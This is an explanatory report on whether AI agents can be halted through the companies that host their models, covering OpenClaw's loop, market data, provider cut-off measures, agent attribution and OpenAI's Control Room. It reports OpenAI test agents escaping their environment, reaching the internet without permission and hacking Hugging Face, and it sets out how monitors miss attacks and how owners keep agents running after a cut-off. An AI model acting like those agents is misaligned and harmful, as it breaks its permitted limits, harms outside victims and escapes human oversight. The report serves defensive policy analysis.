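# Can AI agents be stopped through the companies that host their models?

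## What does an AI agent need from a model provider to keep running?

An AI agent is a program that calls an AI model repeatedly and carries out the actions the model chooses. People use agents to write software, sort email and run errands on the web, often for hours with nobody watching. The model makes the decisions, and ordinary software called the harness does everything else, including keeping the agent's files, running its tools and sending the model its next request. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes the agent as a control loop around the model, and notes that people often treat the model and the product as one thing.

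The harness and the model usually run on different machines with different owners. The harness runs on the operator's laptop or a rented server. The model runs in the data centre of a model provider, a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google that developed the model and serves it to customers. The harness reaches the model through a model API, an interface that takes requests over the internet, each with a key tied to a customer's account. An agent built this way buys inference, the running of a trained model, from another company one request at a time, and that company can refuse the next request. Since a few companies serve a great many agents, refusals by those companies could in principle stop a great many agents. How well this would work as an off-switch depends first on what an agent loses when the provider stops answering its requests.

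### One cycle of an OpenClaw agent

OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent that became popular in early 2026, is a useful example because its documentation explains nearly every step. The software engineer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, he renamed it Moltbot in January at the request of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. It was later renamed OpenClaw. It runs on a computer controlled by its owner, who talks to it through a messaging app. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, describes the March 2026 version as one long-running process that combines a gateway for incoming messages, a controller for the language model and a component that executes tools. Tran's *Lessons from Moltbook* (2026) describes owners giving such agents access to their email,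 calendars and workflows, as well as to files and shell commands where the owners allowed it.

An OpenClaw agent needs no message to start work. A timer, which OpenClaw calls the heartbeat, wakes it every 30 minutes by default, or every hour if the owner connects to Anthropic with an account login or token. One waking goes like this:

1. The timer goes off in the gateway. If other scheduled work is under way, the heartbeat waits. If the owner's checklist (a small text file, HEARTBEAT.md) exists but is blank, OpenClaw skips the run to save the cost of a request.
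2. The harness gathers context: standing instructions, descriptions of the agent's skills, the conversation so far, and a prompt telling the model to follow the checklist and to reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention.
3. The harness sends all of this to the model, with the key. With the full conversation attached it can come to about 100,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read text.
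4. The model returns either a final reply or a structured request for a tool, such as a search of the inbox for unread mail.
5. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the model returns a final reply.
6. The harness saves the transcript. It discards a bare HEARTBEAT_OK, forwards anything else if the owner has set a destination, and waits for the timer.

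OpenClaw's *Agent loop* gives the sequence of steps as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence. With a hosted model, inference is the step that runs on the provider's computers. On tool execution, Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." But Anthropic runs a few tools on its own servers, including web search and a sandbox for running code. An agent that relies on those tools loses them when it loses access to the model.

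An agent can make several requests each time it wakes. For example, if the model reads the checklist, searches the inbox and sends the owner one message, one step at a time, the harness makes four requests. The first three each obtain a tool call, and the last reports the outcome of the final call and collects the closing reply. The provider can refuse any of them, so a busy agent needs the provider to accept a new request every few seconds or minutes.

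### What a refused request stops

When a provider refuses a request, the harness receives an error code. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists 401 for a revoked or expired key, 402 for a billing problem, 403 for a key without permission and 429 for a customer over its rate or spending limit. Anthropic's software library retries a rate-limited request twice by default, because the problem may be temporary, but retrying won't fix a revoked key. In every case the harness gets no next action, so the agent makes no new decisions. It cannot read an email and work out a reply, or notice that its last command failed and try something else.

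The agent's files and its memory of the task stay on the owner's disk even if the provider refuses its requests. Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the customer sends the full conversation with every request. The harness can therefore send the saved conversation again later, to the same model or a different one.

The agent's other credentials also keep working after a provider revokes its own key. Krebs on Security (2026) reports a warning from the penetration tester Jamieson O'Reilly that OpenClaw's configuration file contains every credential the agent uses, from API keys to the secrets that open connected accounts. Anyone or anything else on that machine can go on using the key to the owner's mailbox, for example.

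Scheduled jobs keep firing even when the provider refuses the agent's requests. OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains that schedules run inside the gateway process, not the model, and that OpenClaw stores them in a local database, so they survive a restart. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* distinguishes agent messages, which need a model, from commands, which run in the machine's shell without a model call. If the provider refuses an agent message, it fails, but the job stays on the schedule, and OpenClaw logs the error and notifies the owner. A command, such as a script that checks a queue every fifteen minutes, runs exactly as before. Only someone with administrator rights over the gateway can create command jobs in OpenClaw, which limits what a confused agent can leave behind, but a hostile owner has those rights and can prepare such jobs in advance.

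Programs the agent has already started also keep running, at least for a while. According to OpenClaw, on some of its remote workers a command the agent has put in the background continues after the agent's turn ends or somebody cancels that turn. Most such commands have a timeout, but the owner or agent can set it to zero to let a program run indefinitely. Losing access to the model also doesn't undo messages the agent has already sent, or payments and deletions it has already made.

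When a provider refuses an agent's requests, the agent's surroundings stay as they were after its last completed step. If the agent is doing harm by mistake, such as deleting the wrong emails in batches, this mostly solves the problem, because each new batch needs a new decision from the model. But a refusal can also leave a job half done. If an agent takes a website down to update it and then loses access to its model, it won't put the site back up.

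### Three ways to run the model

All this assumes that the model belongs to the company refusing the request. The agent's owner has other choices, which Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) explains in a page of instructions. Hugging Face, which runs the main public library of downloadable models, published the guide on March 27, as Anthropic was limiting the use of Claude subscriptions in outside agent platforms.

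An AI agent's operator usually buys access to a model from its developer. Anthropic, for example, does not publish Claude's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so nobody can download Claude and run it themselves. The developer can see which account sent each request and can close that account.

An owner can instead choose an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and rent access to it from an inference host, a company that runs models it did not develop. Hugging Face's guide recommends GLM-5, accessed through a service that passes each request to one of several hosts. The agent still depends on a company with a server and a list of customers. But any company with enough hardware can serve the same weights, so if one host refuses, others can still offer the model.

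The owner can instead run an open-weight model on hardware they control, which is called local inference. The guide's example uses the free program llama.cpp to run Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which the guide says works well with 32 gigabytes of memory. The OpenClaw settings then point to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. The harness and its schedules stay the same. Because no outside company receives the requests, no outside company can refuse them.

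Local inference has its own dependencies. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) argues that it reduces reliance on the big cloud companies but concentrates influence in the places where people find, convert and load models, especially Hugging Face. That influence mostly affects whether people can get a model. Removing a model from the library does not stop a copy that the owner has already downloaded.

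### The kill-switch claim

OpenClaw drew wide attention partly through Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum meant for AI agents, where many participants were OpenClaw agents. They posted about parody lobster religions and debated consciousness while humans watched. This raised the question of who could stop the agents if they started doing harm.

One view is that Anthropic and OpenAI held a kill switch over these agents in early 2026, because the agents relied on their hosted models, and that the switch would disappear once local models became good enough to take over. The claim about early 2026 depends on how many agents really used those hosted models and whether they could have moved elsewhere at short notice. The prediction depends on the capability gap between the best hosted models and the best open-weight ones. Hugging Face's guide is evidence that owners could switch their agents to other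 models by late March. It is weak evidence that the alternatives worked well, because Hugging Face benefits when people switch, and it doesn't include a count of the owners who did.

Sources also disagree somewhat about how much difference published weights make. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if a dangerous model is public and small enough to run on a computing cluster nobody monitors, preventing people from running it could become effectively impossible. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that running open-weight models at scale still takes specialised hardware, which is typically in central clusters and beyond most actors' budgets, so authorities still have a place to intervene. These positions are compatible because authorities may be able to stop a fleet of a million agents even if they can't stop a determined owner with one good computer.

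Moltbook advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but that figure is a very poor guide to how many agents a provider could have stopped. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the security company found the site's database open to anyone and counted about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. The site didn't limit how fast one person could register agents or check that an "agent" was an AI, so a human with a short script could post as one. Wiz's researcher Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) that he had directed his own agent to register a million users. The number of owners is a better guide to scale because providers deal with account holders, though it isn't a count of accounts at Anthropic or OpenAI. Wiz also found OpenAI keys in private messages between agents, so the account behind a request may not belong to the person running the agent.

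### Switches by design and switches by accident

Some companies build off-switches on purpose. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. At OpenAI, a monitoring system alerts staff when one of the company's agents appears to be doing something dangerous, and staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Both systems come with a procedure for deciding what to stop and someone responsible for stopping it.

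Model providers can deliberately cut off customers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on running models, lists Anthropic's ability to throttle, suspend or terminate access as an off-switch, and notes that Anthropic had not published its criteria in full or documented an appeal process. But Anthropic has this power to enforce its usage policy, customer by customer. It would act as a kill switch for agents in general because the models they work best with come from a few sellers. Nobody designed the market that way, and a cheap and capable open-weight model could weaken the kill switch in a week, even if no provider reduced its enforcement.

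### Four tests

There are several ways to judge whether such a switch works, and they can give conflicting answers. One is *reach*, which is how many of the agents in question a cut-off affects. It affects an agent only if the agent's next request goes to a company that is refusing to serve it.

*Speed* is the time between an agent's first harmful act and its last. A provider's refusal takes effect quickly, because a working agent soon needs another response from the model and an idle one needs a response when it resumes. The provider may take much longer to notice the harm and decide to act, and programs already running may add to the delay.

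*Precision* is how well the cut-off avoids affecting anything other than the target agent. Withdrawing a whole model would cut off every agent, hospital, school and software company that uses it. Closing one account affects far fewer users, but it may still halt 87 harmless agents to stop a harmful one.

The remaining test is *lasting effect*, or whether a stopped agent stays stopped. This depends largely on what the operator wants. When OpenClaw's scheduled job fails because no model is available, the operator gets a notice. An operator whose agent has been deleting the wrong emails can then cancel the job and repair the damage. A fraudster who gets the same notice still has the files, passwords and full record of the work, and can give them to another model to continue.

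## How many agents depend on a few hosted models?

No public register lists AI agents and the models they call, so any estimate of how many depend on a few hosted models relies on partial evidence. That evidence comes from a survey of well-known products and from totals published by companies that carry or track AI traffic. The two sources give very different impressions, largely because one counts products and the other counts traffic.

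### Thirty prominent products

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues documented 30 agents as they stood on December 31, 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept only those that could work with little supervision, plan towards a broad goal, change things through tools and handle loosely specified tasks. Each agent also needed some sign of importance, which could be 10,000 web searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or appeared on one of several lists of leading AI companies. It also had to be a public, general-purpose product that people could use without software engineering skills. Twelve of the 30 are chat applications such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, five are browser agents, and thirteen are platforms on which businesses set up agents for routine work.

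The team worked from public documents and, where possible, demos, and ran no experiments. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index's information about a product's model therefore comes mostly from what its developer chose to publish.

Apart from the five Chinese agents in the sample of 30, almost all the agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make ten of the 30 agents, so they could stop those by switching off their own products. Most of the others use models bought from these companies. HubSpot's agents, for example, run only on OpenAI models, and the customer doesn't pick which one.

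Nine of the 30 agents explicitly let the user choose between providers, a feature typical of the business platforms. This makes users less dependent on any single provider, but a user who moves from Claude to GPT still buys from one of the same three companies. Leon Staufer, who led the work, warned that a fault in one model "could cascade across hundreds of AI agents". Staufer was referring to outages, price changes and safety problems, but the effects of a provider deliberately refusing service would spread in the same way.

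The sample leaves out many of the agents that would be hardest to stop. Someone who builds an agent at home has no public product to list, and a small open-source project has too few GitHub stars to qualify. Staufer and colleagues also excluded toolkits for programmers, agents built for a single field and agents that companies use only internally. The method can't find criminals' agents, because criminals don't publish product documentation. OpenClaw, which was about a month old at the cut-off date, isn't among the 30 either.

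### What agents send through OpenRouter

Agents' actual requests are easier to see at OpenRouter, which gives customers access to hundreds of models through one account and passes each request to one of several models or providers. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens sent between December 2025 and November 2026.

OpenRouter doesn't know whether a person or an agent is using an API key, so it guesses from how the key is used. It scores each key from 0 to 1 on seven signals, including how often requests use tools, how quickly they follow one another and how many turns a conversation takes. A key that scores 0.5 or more counts as agentic. By this measure, agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. Over the same period, the share of tokens going to open-weight models rose from 31% to 78%.

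The 78% covers all traffic, including people typing into chat windows, but it still implies a minimum for agents. Even if every token from the other keys, 21% of the total, went to an open-weight model, the remaining 57 percentage points must have come from agents. Agents sent 79% of all tokens, so that is 72% of their traffic. Earlier in November the open-weight share was 73%, which would lower the minimum to 66%. So at least about two-thirds of agent tokens on OpenRouter went to open-weight models that month.

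The same calculation gives a different result for spending. Agentic keys accounted for 54% of spending on OpenRouter in November, and nearly three-quarters of all spending went to closed models. At least half of agents' spending must therefore have gone to closed models.

Most of the open-weight traffic goes to Chinese models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that in the week ending November 22, six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and processed 111 of the 210 trillion tokens, or 53%. The three American models in the top nine processed 9%. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July the top five models were all Chinese and open-weight. If the six Chinese models in November's top nine were open-weight too, Chinese open-weight models processed between 53% and 78% of OpenRouter's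 tokens. These are shares of all traffic, not of agent traffic alone.

These shares change quickly. A year earlier, only one Chinese model was in the top nine. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December 2026 show that token use of Tencent's Hy4 flash fell 65% in a week, only weeks after the model launched. An estimate of reach based on this source could be out of date within a month.

### Why the shares differ

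OpenRouter measures only the traffic that passes through it. Yicai Global points out that its figures leave out requests sent directly to a model's developer, use through the big cloud companies, and models that firms run on their own premises. Other sources cover some of this missing usage.

Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports on the AI Gateway, a router run by the software company Vercel. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, gives a figure for businesses that use the data company Databricks, which calculates its split between open-weight and closed models only from the models it hosts. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates what businesses spend on model APIs. *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), from the payments company Ramp, counts customers rather than spending, by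 recording which AI companies American businesses pay.

| Source | Date | What it counts | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staufer and colleagues | End of 2025 | Prominent agent products | Nearly all outside China | Few outside China |
| OpenRouter | Late November 2026 | Tokens | 22% | 78% |
| OpenRouter | November 2026 | Spending | Nearly 75% | Just over 25% |
| Kitson, on Vercel | August 2026 | Tokens | 44% | 56% |
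| Kitson, on Vercel | August 2026 | Spending | 86% (Anthropic alone 64%) | 14% |
| Blake, on Databricks | November 2026 | Business tokens | 69% | 31%, up from 7% in July |
| Menlo Ventures | 2026 | Business spending on APIs | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | 4% (but 19% of usage) |
| Ramp | June 2026 | Paying US businesses | Anthropic 42.4%, OpenAI 39.5% | No direct count |

Price differences explain much of the spread. Judging by the shares in the table, a token from a closed model costs on average about ten times as much as one from an open-weight model on OpenRouter, and about eight times as much on Vercel. An operator can therefore send most of an agent's tokens to a cheap model and still spend most of the money on Claude.

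The customers differ too. Routers attract people who want to mix models, since a company that uses only Claude has little need of one. Ramp found that only 5.8% of American businesses that spend on AI used platforms offering many models, its rough proxy for the use of open-weight and Chinese models. Their median spend was $248 per employee in June, against $10.59 for AI-spending businesses generally. Of the businesses using these platforms, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

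Menlo Ventures, which puts Anthropic first, is an investor in Anthropic. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey of large companies from the start of 2026, gave OpenAI about 56% of spending on models, and The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* notes that a16z is an investor in OpenAI. The months between the two reports may explain some of the disagreement, since a16z also found Anthropic gaining. For an off-switch, the companies' combined share matters much more than which one leads, and in Menlo's figures Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive 95% of business spending on APIs.

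None of these sources gives the number of agents, and token counts are a particularly bad substitute. The average agentic request on OpenRouter in October carried 86,200 tokens, and the typical gap between requests was 8.5 seconds. An agent sending requests of that size at that pace would use more than 36 million tokens an hour. An OpenClaw assistant that wakes every half hour, sends 100,000 tokens each time and finds nothing to do uses 200,000 an hour. The busy agent therefore adds as much to the token count as about 180 idle ones. Spending figures are similarly skewed towards a few big customers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports from Ramp's data that 1% of businesses bring in 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue.

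### The layers of supply

Even when the model is known, the company that can refuse the agent's next request may not be the one that developed the model. There can be several other companies between the two.

Large cloud companies resell closed models. Databricks also hosts Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok alongside open-weight models. A router such as OpenRouter, which can get Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, Google or Amazon's Bedrock service, adds another layer because its customers may have no account with the developer or the cloud company. A product such as HubSpot's also adds a layer, because its users are customers of HubSpot, which is itself a customer of OpenAI.

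Each company in the chain can refuse its own customers. If OpenRouter closes an account, the agents using it lose every model they reached that way, even if the models' developers disagree. If Anthropic closes an account, the operator may still have one at Amazon, which also sells access to Claude, though how quickly an agent could switch is a separate question. A count of developers therefore understates the number of companies through which agents can reach models.

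Many more companies can host an open-weight model than a closed one. OpenRouter had 131 inference providers by November 2026, up from 78 a year earlier, though that total includes sellers of closed models, and no single model is available from all 131. One version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash accounted for 31% of OpenRouter tokens in the week to November 22, but that traffic needn't depend on DeepSeek alone, because the model is open-weight.

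OpenRouter's 78% is the share of its traffic that would continue if only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google cut agents off. Companies could still control that traffic, because every token passed through OpenRouter and then through a host, and either could have refused the request. The figure doesn't include agents that use local inference, since they don't appear in router data. To stop the remaining traffic, OpenRouter would have to refuse it too, and so would the hosts its customers could go to directly, probably in several countries.

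### Reach over different operators

At the end of 2025, three companies could have stopped nearly all the prominent agents made outside China, or at least forced their makers to find another model quickly. The evidence that they could still do so is weaker. By August, teams building software through Vercel's router sent more than half of their tokens to open-weight models. But those teams still spent 86% of their money on closed models, which suggests that they keep them for the work they value most. A joint refusal by the three companies would probably disrupt most commercial agents today. It is less clear how many it would stop outright, since a product that already sends its easy steps to a cheap model could try sending the hard ones there too.

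Hobbyists' agents look harder to reach, though the evidence is thinner. In spring 2026, OpenClaw ranked first on OpenRouter's list of apps that agree to have their usage tracked, so many personal agents were already using a service that makes it easy to switch models. If they resemble the other agents there, most of their tokens now go to open-weight models. The list leaves out owners who connect OpenClaw directly to Anthropic or OpenAI, and there may be many of them. If the three big companies refused to serve hobbyist agents, they would probably stop some and miss many others, but the data aren't good enough to estimate a percentage.

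There is no usable figure for hostile operators. None of these sources sorts traffic by purpose, and a criminal using a stolen key is counted as the key's owner. Market averages don't apply to this group either. Most customers choose a model for its price and quality, but someone who expects to be cut off also has a reason to prefer a model that many companies sell or one they can run on their own computer. A fraudster or hacker who needs the best closed model, however, has to get it from its developer or a reseller, and either can refuse.

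## What can a provider shut off, and how does it know what to stop?

A provider can cut off a fraudster who depends on its hosted model by refusing a single request, revoking a key, banning an account, refusing an application, closing a region or withdrawing the model from every customer. These measures differ mainly in how long the decision takes and how many other people lose service.

### From one request to a whole model

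The ratings below are rough judgements from how each measure works, not measured times.

| Measure | What it stops | Speed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one request | One step of one agent | Immediate, if software decides | Very high, but the agent can send another request |
| Revoke a key | Every program using that key | Seconds or minutes after the decision | High if each agent has its own key |
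| Ban an account | All of a customer's keys | As fast as revoking a key, but the decision needs more evidence | High for one person, low for a big company or a reseller |
| Refuse an application | Everyone using one harness, such as OpenClaw | Slower, because the provider must first recognise the application's requests | Low, unless the application itself is the problem |
| Close a region | Every customer in a country | Slow to decide, fast to apply | Very low |
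| Withdraw a model | Every agent using that model | Slow to decide, fast to apply | Lowest |

Software can block a request without waiting for a person, but a single request often doesn't show what an agent is doing, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something the owner would never have approved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows the whole session. OpenAI built it after a model its staff were trying out on long tasks took actions nobody had permitted. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

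A pause like this is useful when an agent is making a mistake, since its owner will usually want it to stop. It does little to stop a hostile operator, because the alert goes to the person doing the harm.

OpenAI also paused access to the whole model while it was building the monitor. This caused little disruption because only a limited group inside the company was using the model. Withdrawing a public model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, is far more disruptive.

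Revoking a key or banning an account stops every agent that uses it. This is a bigger problem with resellers, because many customers' agents can share one account. HubSpot's agents, for example, run on OpenAI's models. If one HubSpot customer's agent starts harassing people, OpenAI can close only HubSpot's account, which would stop every HubSpot agent. OpenAI would do better to ask HubSpot to find the customer, but then how soon the agent stops depends on how quickly HubSpot answers.

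Refusing a whole application is a crude way to stop one bad agent. But if a fault in a popular harness made thousands of agents misbehave at once, refusing that harness would be more precise than banning accounts one by one, and much faster. Closing a region is harder to justify as a way of stopping an agent, because a provider can tell almost nothing about what agents are doing from where its customers live.

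### The victim and the provider see different things

The provider can use any of the narrow measures only if it knows which key or account is behind the harm. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, call this problem agent attribution. In their example, a badly configured price-checking agent overwhelms another company's service with requests. The company can see the traffic and the network addresses it comes from, but nothing in the traffic identifies the model or the account. The model provider has a record of every request the agent sent to the model, linked to an account, but it can't see what the harness does with the replies, so this agent may look like any other that checks prices.

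Investigators can already bridge this gap by combining records from platforms, network companies and banks, using legal process where they need to. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for individual incidents, but they object that each one needs its own investigation across several organisations, while agents can cause incidents faster than people can investigate them.

Their proposal is to send a traceable signal through the agent. It needs an authority, which could be the police, a platform's abuse team or another accountable body acting for the victim, and it has four steps:

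1. The authority places distinctive content where the agent will read it. If the agent accepts messages, the authority can simply write to it. If the agent chooses whom to contact, the authority has to work out where it will go next and leave the content there.
2. The authority notes when the agent read the content. It sends the content and a short time window around that moment to each participating provider.
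3. Each provider searches the requests it received during the window. The search happens inside the provider, so the authority doesn't see other customers' sessions.
4. The provider gets a ranked list of matching sessions, each tied to an account. It can warn the customer, slow the account down or suspend it, or pass the result to the authority for investigation.

The content can be as simple as a made-up reference code in a support message. If the agent passes the message to its model unchanged, the code appears in the provider's logs, which is enough to identify an operator who isn't trying to hide. But speech recognition can transcribe a code incorrectly before it reaches the model, and a program that summarises web pages can leave it out.

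For harder cases, Chocron and colleagues use a combination of ordinary features, such as a caller's mood, the subject of the conversation or the layout of a page. The authority starts with a list of *n* possible features, secretly picks *k* of them at random and works them into what the agent will read. The provider runs a classifier, a small model trained to recognise those features, over the sessions in the window. A session matches if the classifier finds at least *m* of the *k*. Many sessions will contain an angry caller, but few will also contain the other features the authority picked.

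### How well the search works

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on conversations, web pages and an AI agent. The conversations were 200,000 synthetic twelve-turn chats, with a list of 30 possible features. The web pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The agent, which ran on a small Qwen model, attempted fifteen hacking exercises in an isolated environment.

Searching for exact codes recovered every reference code placed in a conversation and every random identifier placed in a server's response during the exercises. A code on a web page must also survive the software that prepares the page for the model. Simple extraction programs kept nearly all the codes in the best positions. When a language model did the extraction, codes in the eight best positions still survived more than 60% of the time.

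The combinations of features also did well, but with more errors:

| Setting | Features needed for a match | Marked sessions or pages found | Unmarked ones wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

A large provider could plausibly have a million sessions active during the window. At the 1.5% false-match rate in the last column, its search would return about 15,000 innocent sessions along with the one it wants. No provider should suspend accounts on that basis, and even reviewing the sessions would take a long time. Under a stricter rule, in which the authority planted nine features in a conversation and the provider required six, false matches fell to 0.2%, or 2,000 in a million, but the search found only 79% of the marked conversations. Marking the agent a second time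 with new features might help more. If the errors were independent, the false-match rate would fall from 1.5% to about 0.02%, or 225 sessions in a million, but the agent would have to stay within reach long enough to read both sets.

The exact codes look ready for a serious trial, while the combinations are better for narrowing an investigation. Results may well be worse in practice. The conversations were synthetic, and the false-match rate for the hacking exercises rests on only 150 unmarked sessions. The marked web pages and exercise sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. Chocron and colleagues did not compare sessions of equal length.

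The method also requires the provider to keep its logs long enough to search them and to trust the authority's request. It covers open-weight models on rented servers, but an authority that doesn't know which host served the agent may have to contact many of them. It doesn't cover agents whose models run on the operator's own hardware, since no company has logs to search. A match also only identifies an account, and if the agent used a stolen key, that account belongs to another victim.

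### A provider that missed its own agents

OpenAI had few of these difficulties in July 2026. It owned the servers, the logs, the model and the agents, and could stop any of them without consulting a customer. Even so, it did not begin to stop its agents until eight days after they broke into another company's systems.

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability inside OpenAI, with weaker safeguards than the company puts on its products. They left their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, among other places. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this sequence:

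- **Late May:** Agents gain access to the internet without permission during training. An internal team notices some of this, and also sees an agent using an unauthorised message board.
- **July 4 to 8:** Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal software service. Security staff open an incident and rebuild the service, and the hacking tests resume. The people leading the response don't know about the message board. By July 8 the agents are back on the internet.
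- **July 11 and 12:** The agents break into Hugging Face's servers and widen their access.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announces the intrusion.
- **July 19:** A security alert about unusual use of credentials prompts OpenAI to investigate. It begins stopping the test runs.
- **July 20:** OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face.
- **July 21:** OpenAI discloses its involvement.

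Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the agents hacked four other services, which it does not name.

Fifty-four days passed between the first unauthorised internet access, on May 26, and the first stopped test runs. The delay came mostly from problems in detecting and reporting the activity, not in stopping the runs. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used this software on many training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little generous, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident and improving its monitoring of this kind of behaviour. The lack of monitoring doesn't fully explain the delay, because somebody had noticed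 the activity in May and the information didn't reach the people who could have acted on it.

Better monitors won't catch everything either. Axios reports that Anthropic designed 40 simulated attacks to test its monitoring and ran the monitoring ten times on each. The monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks, and it caught only eight in all ten runs.

Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack, contained it and began to reconstruct what the agents had done, but Chocron and colleagues point out that nothing in the traffic showed that OpenAI was involved. The two companies had to connect their investigations to find that link. A planted code might have revealed it sooner, but only if OpenAI had searched its internal research runs as well as its customers' accounts. A search designed to find a customer could easily have missed the internal runs.

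Two months later, OpenAI detected a problem quickly but was slow to stop it. On September 20, another agent reached the internet from a training environment and put questions to an outside chatbot. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If this alert counted as severe, they missed OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for pausing an activity by about two hours.

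### Control Room

In early September, with an AI Kill Switch Act already before Congress, OpenAI told two House Democrats in a letter that its engineers were working on automatic shutdown (Reuters, *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*, 2026). In November the company announced a central system for stopping models run for research, including agents in training and tests. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

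OpenAI's Control Room stops a training job much as a provider refuses a customer. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job itself. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests inference, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped.

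The 35-second delay is a maximum. It exists because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. An agent that sent a request every 8.5 seconds, the typical gap on OpenRouter in October, could make about four more requests after the order to stop. That could be enough to delete some files, but 35 seconds is a large improvement on two and a half hours.

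Control Room also refuses requests if it breaks down or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, so an agent gains nothing by disabling it. But a fault in Control Room can also halt legitimate research until engineers repair it. 凤凰网 reports that this protection covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, and that OpenAI is extending it to other research.

The 35 seconds start at the decision to stop, so Control Room would not have helped during the weeks in May, June and July when nobody made that decision. It might have helped a lot in September, when staff got an alert within minutes but the automatic stop failed.

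### Stopping agents that belong to customers

OpenAI gives less detail about stopping the models it serves to customers. According to 凤凰网, it says these run on a more centralised system, which already has ways to take down a deployed model and respond to emergencies. This is believable, since OpenAI already checks customers' keys when they send requests. But the statement includes no time limit, and taking down a deployed model is the broadest measure available, so the statement is little evidence of how fast OpenAI can find and stop one customer's agent.

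Customers' agents have some protections that the July tests lacked. OpenAI lists standing instructions to the model, the harness around it, automatic review of its actions, and classifiers that look for unsafe content. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding infrastructure during the same hacking test. With ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions, the rate could fall more than 100-fold. This is encouraging for ChatGPT users, but less so for agents like OpenClaw, which use their own harness and instructions.

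OpenAI knows less about what customers' agents are doing than it did about its own research agents. It could read everything the research agents did and knew what task it had given them, but it sees only the requests a customer's agent sends and often has to guess the agent's purpose. An agent looking for weaknesses in a company's website may be working for that company. If OpenAI set its monitors to stop every such agent within 35 seconds, it would cut off many security teams.

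### When the customer is the attacker

Hostile customers have used hosted models even for serious crimes. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to run an espionage campaign. Chocron and colleagues say the campaign had roughly thirty targets, and cite it as evidence that capable attackers still depend on hosted models.

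Anthropic said that it detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them. Revoking an account's access is quick, so most of that time goes to finding the other accounts and the victims, whom Anthropic also had to warn. Banning the first account immediately may alert the attackers before the investigator finds the rest, but waiting lets the spying continue. This dilemma doesn't arise with a confused agent, because its owner isn't trying to keep it running. The provider can stop it first and investigate afterwards.

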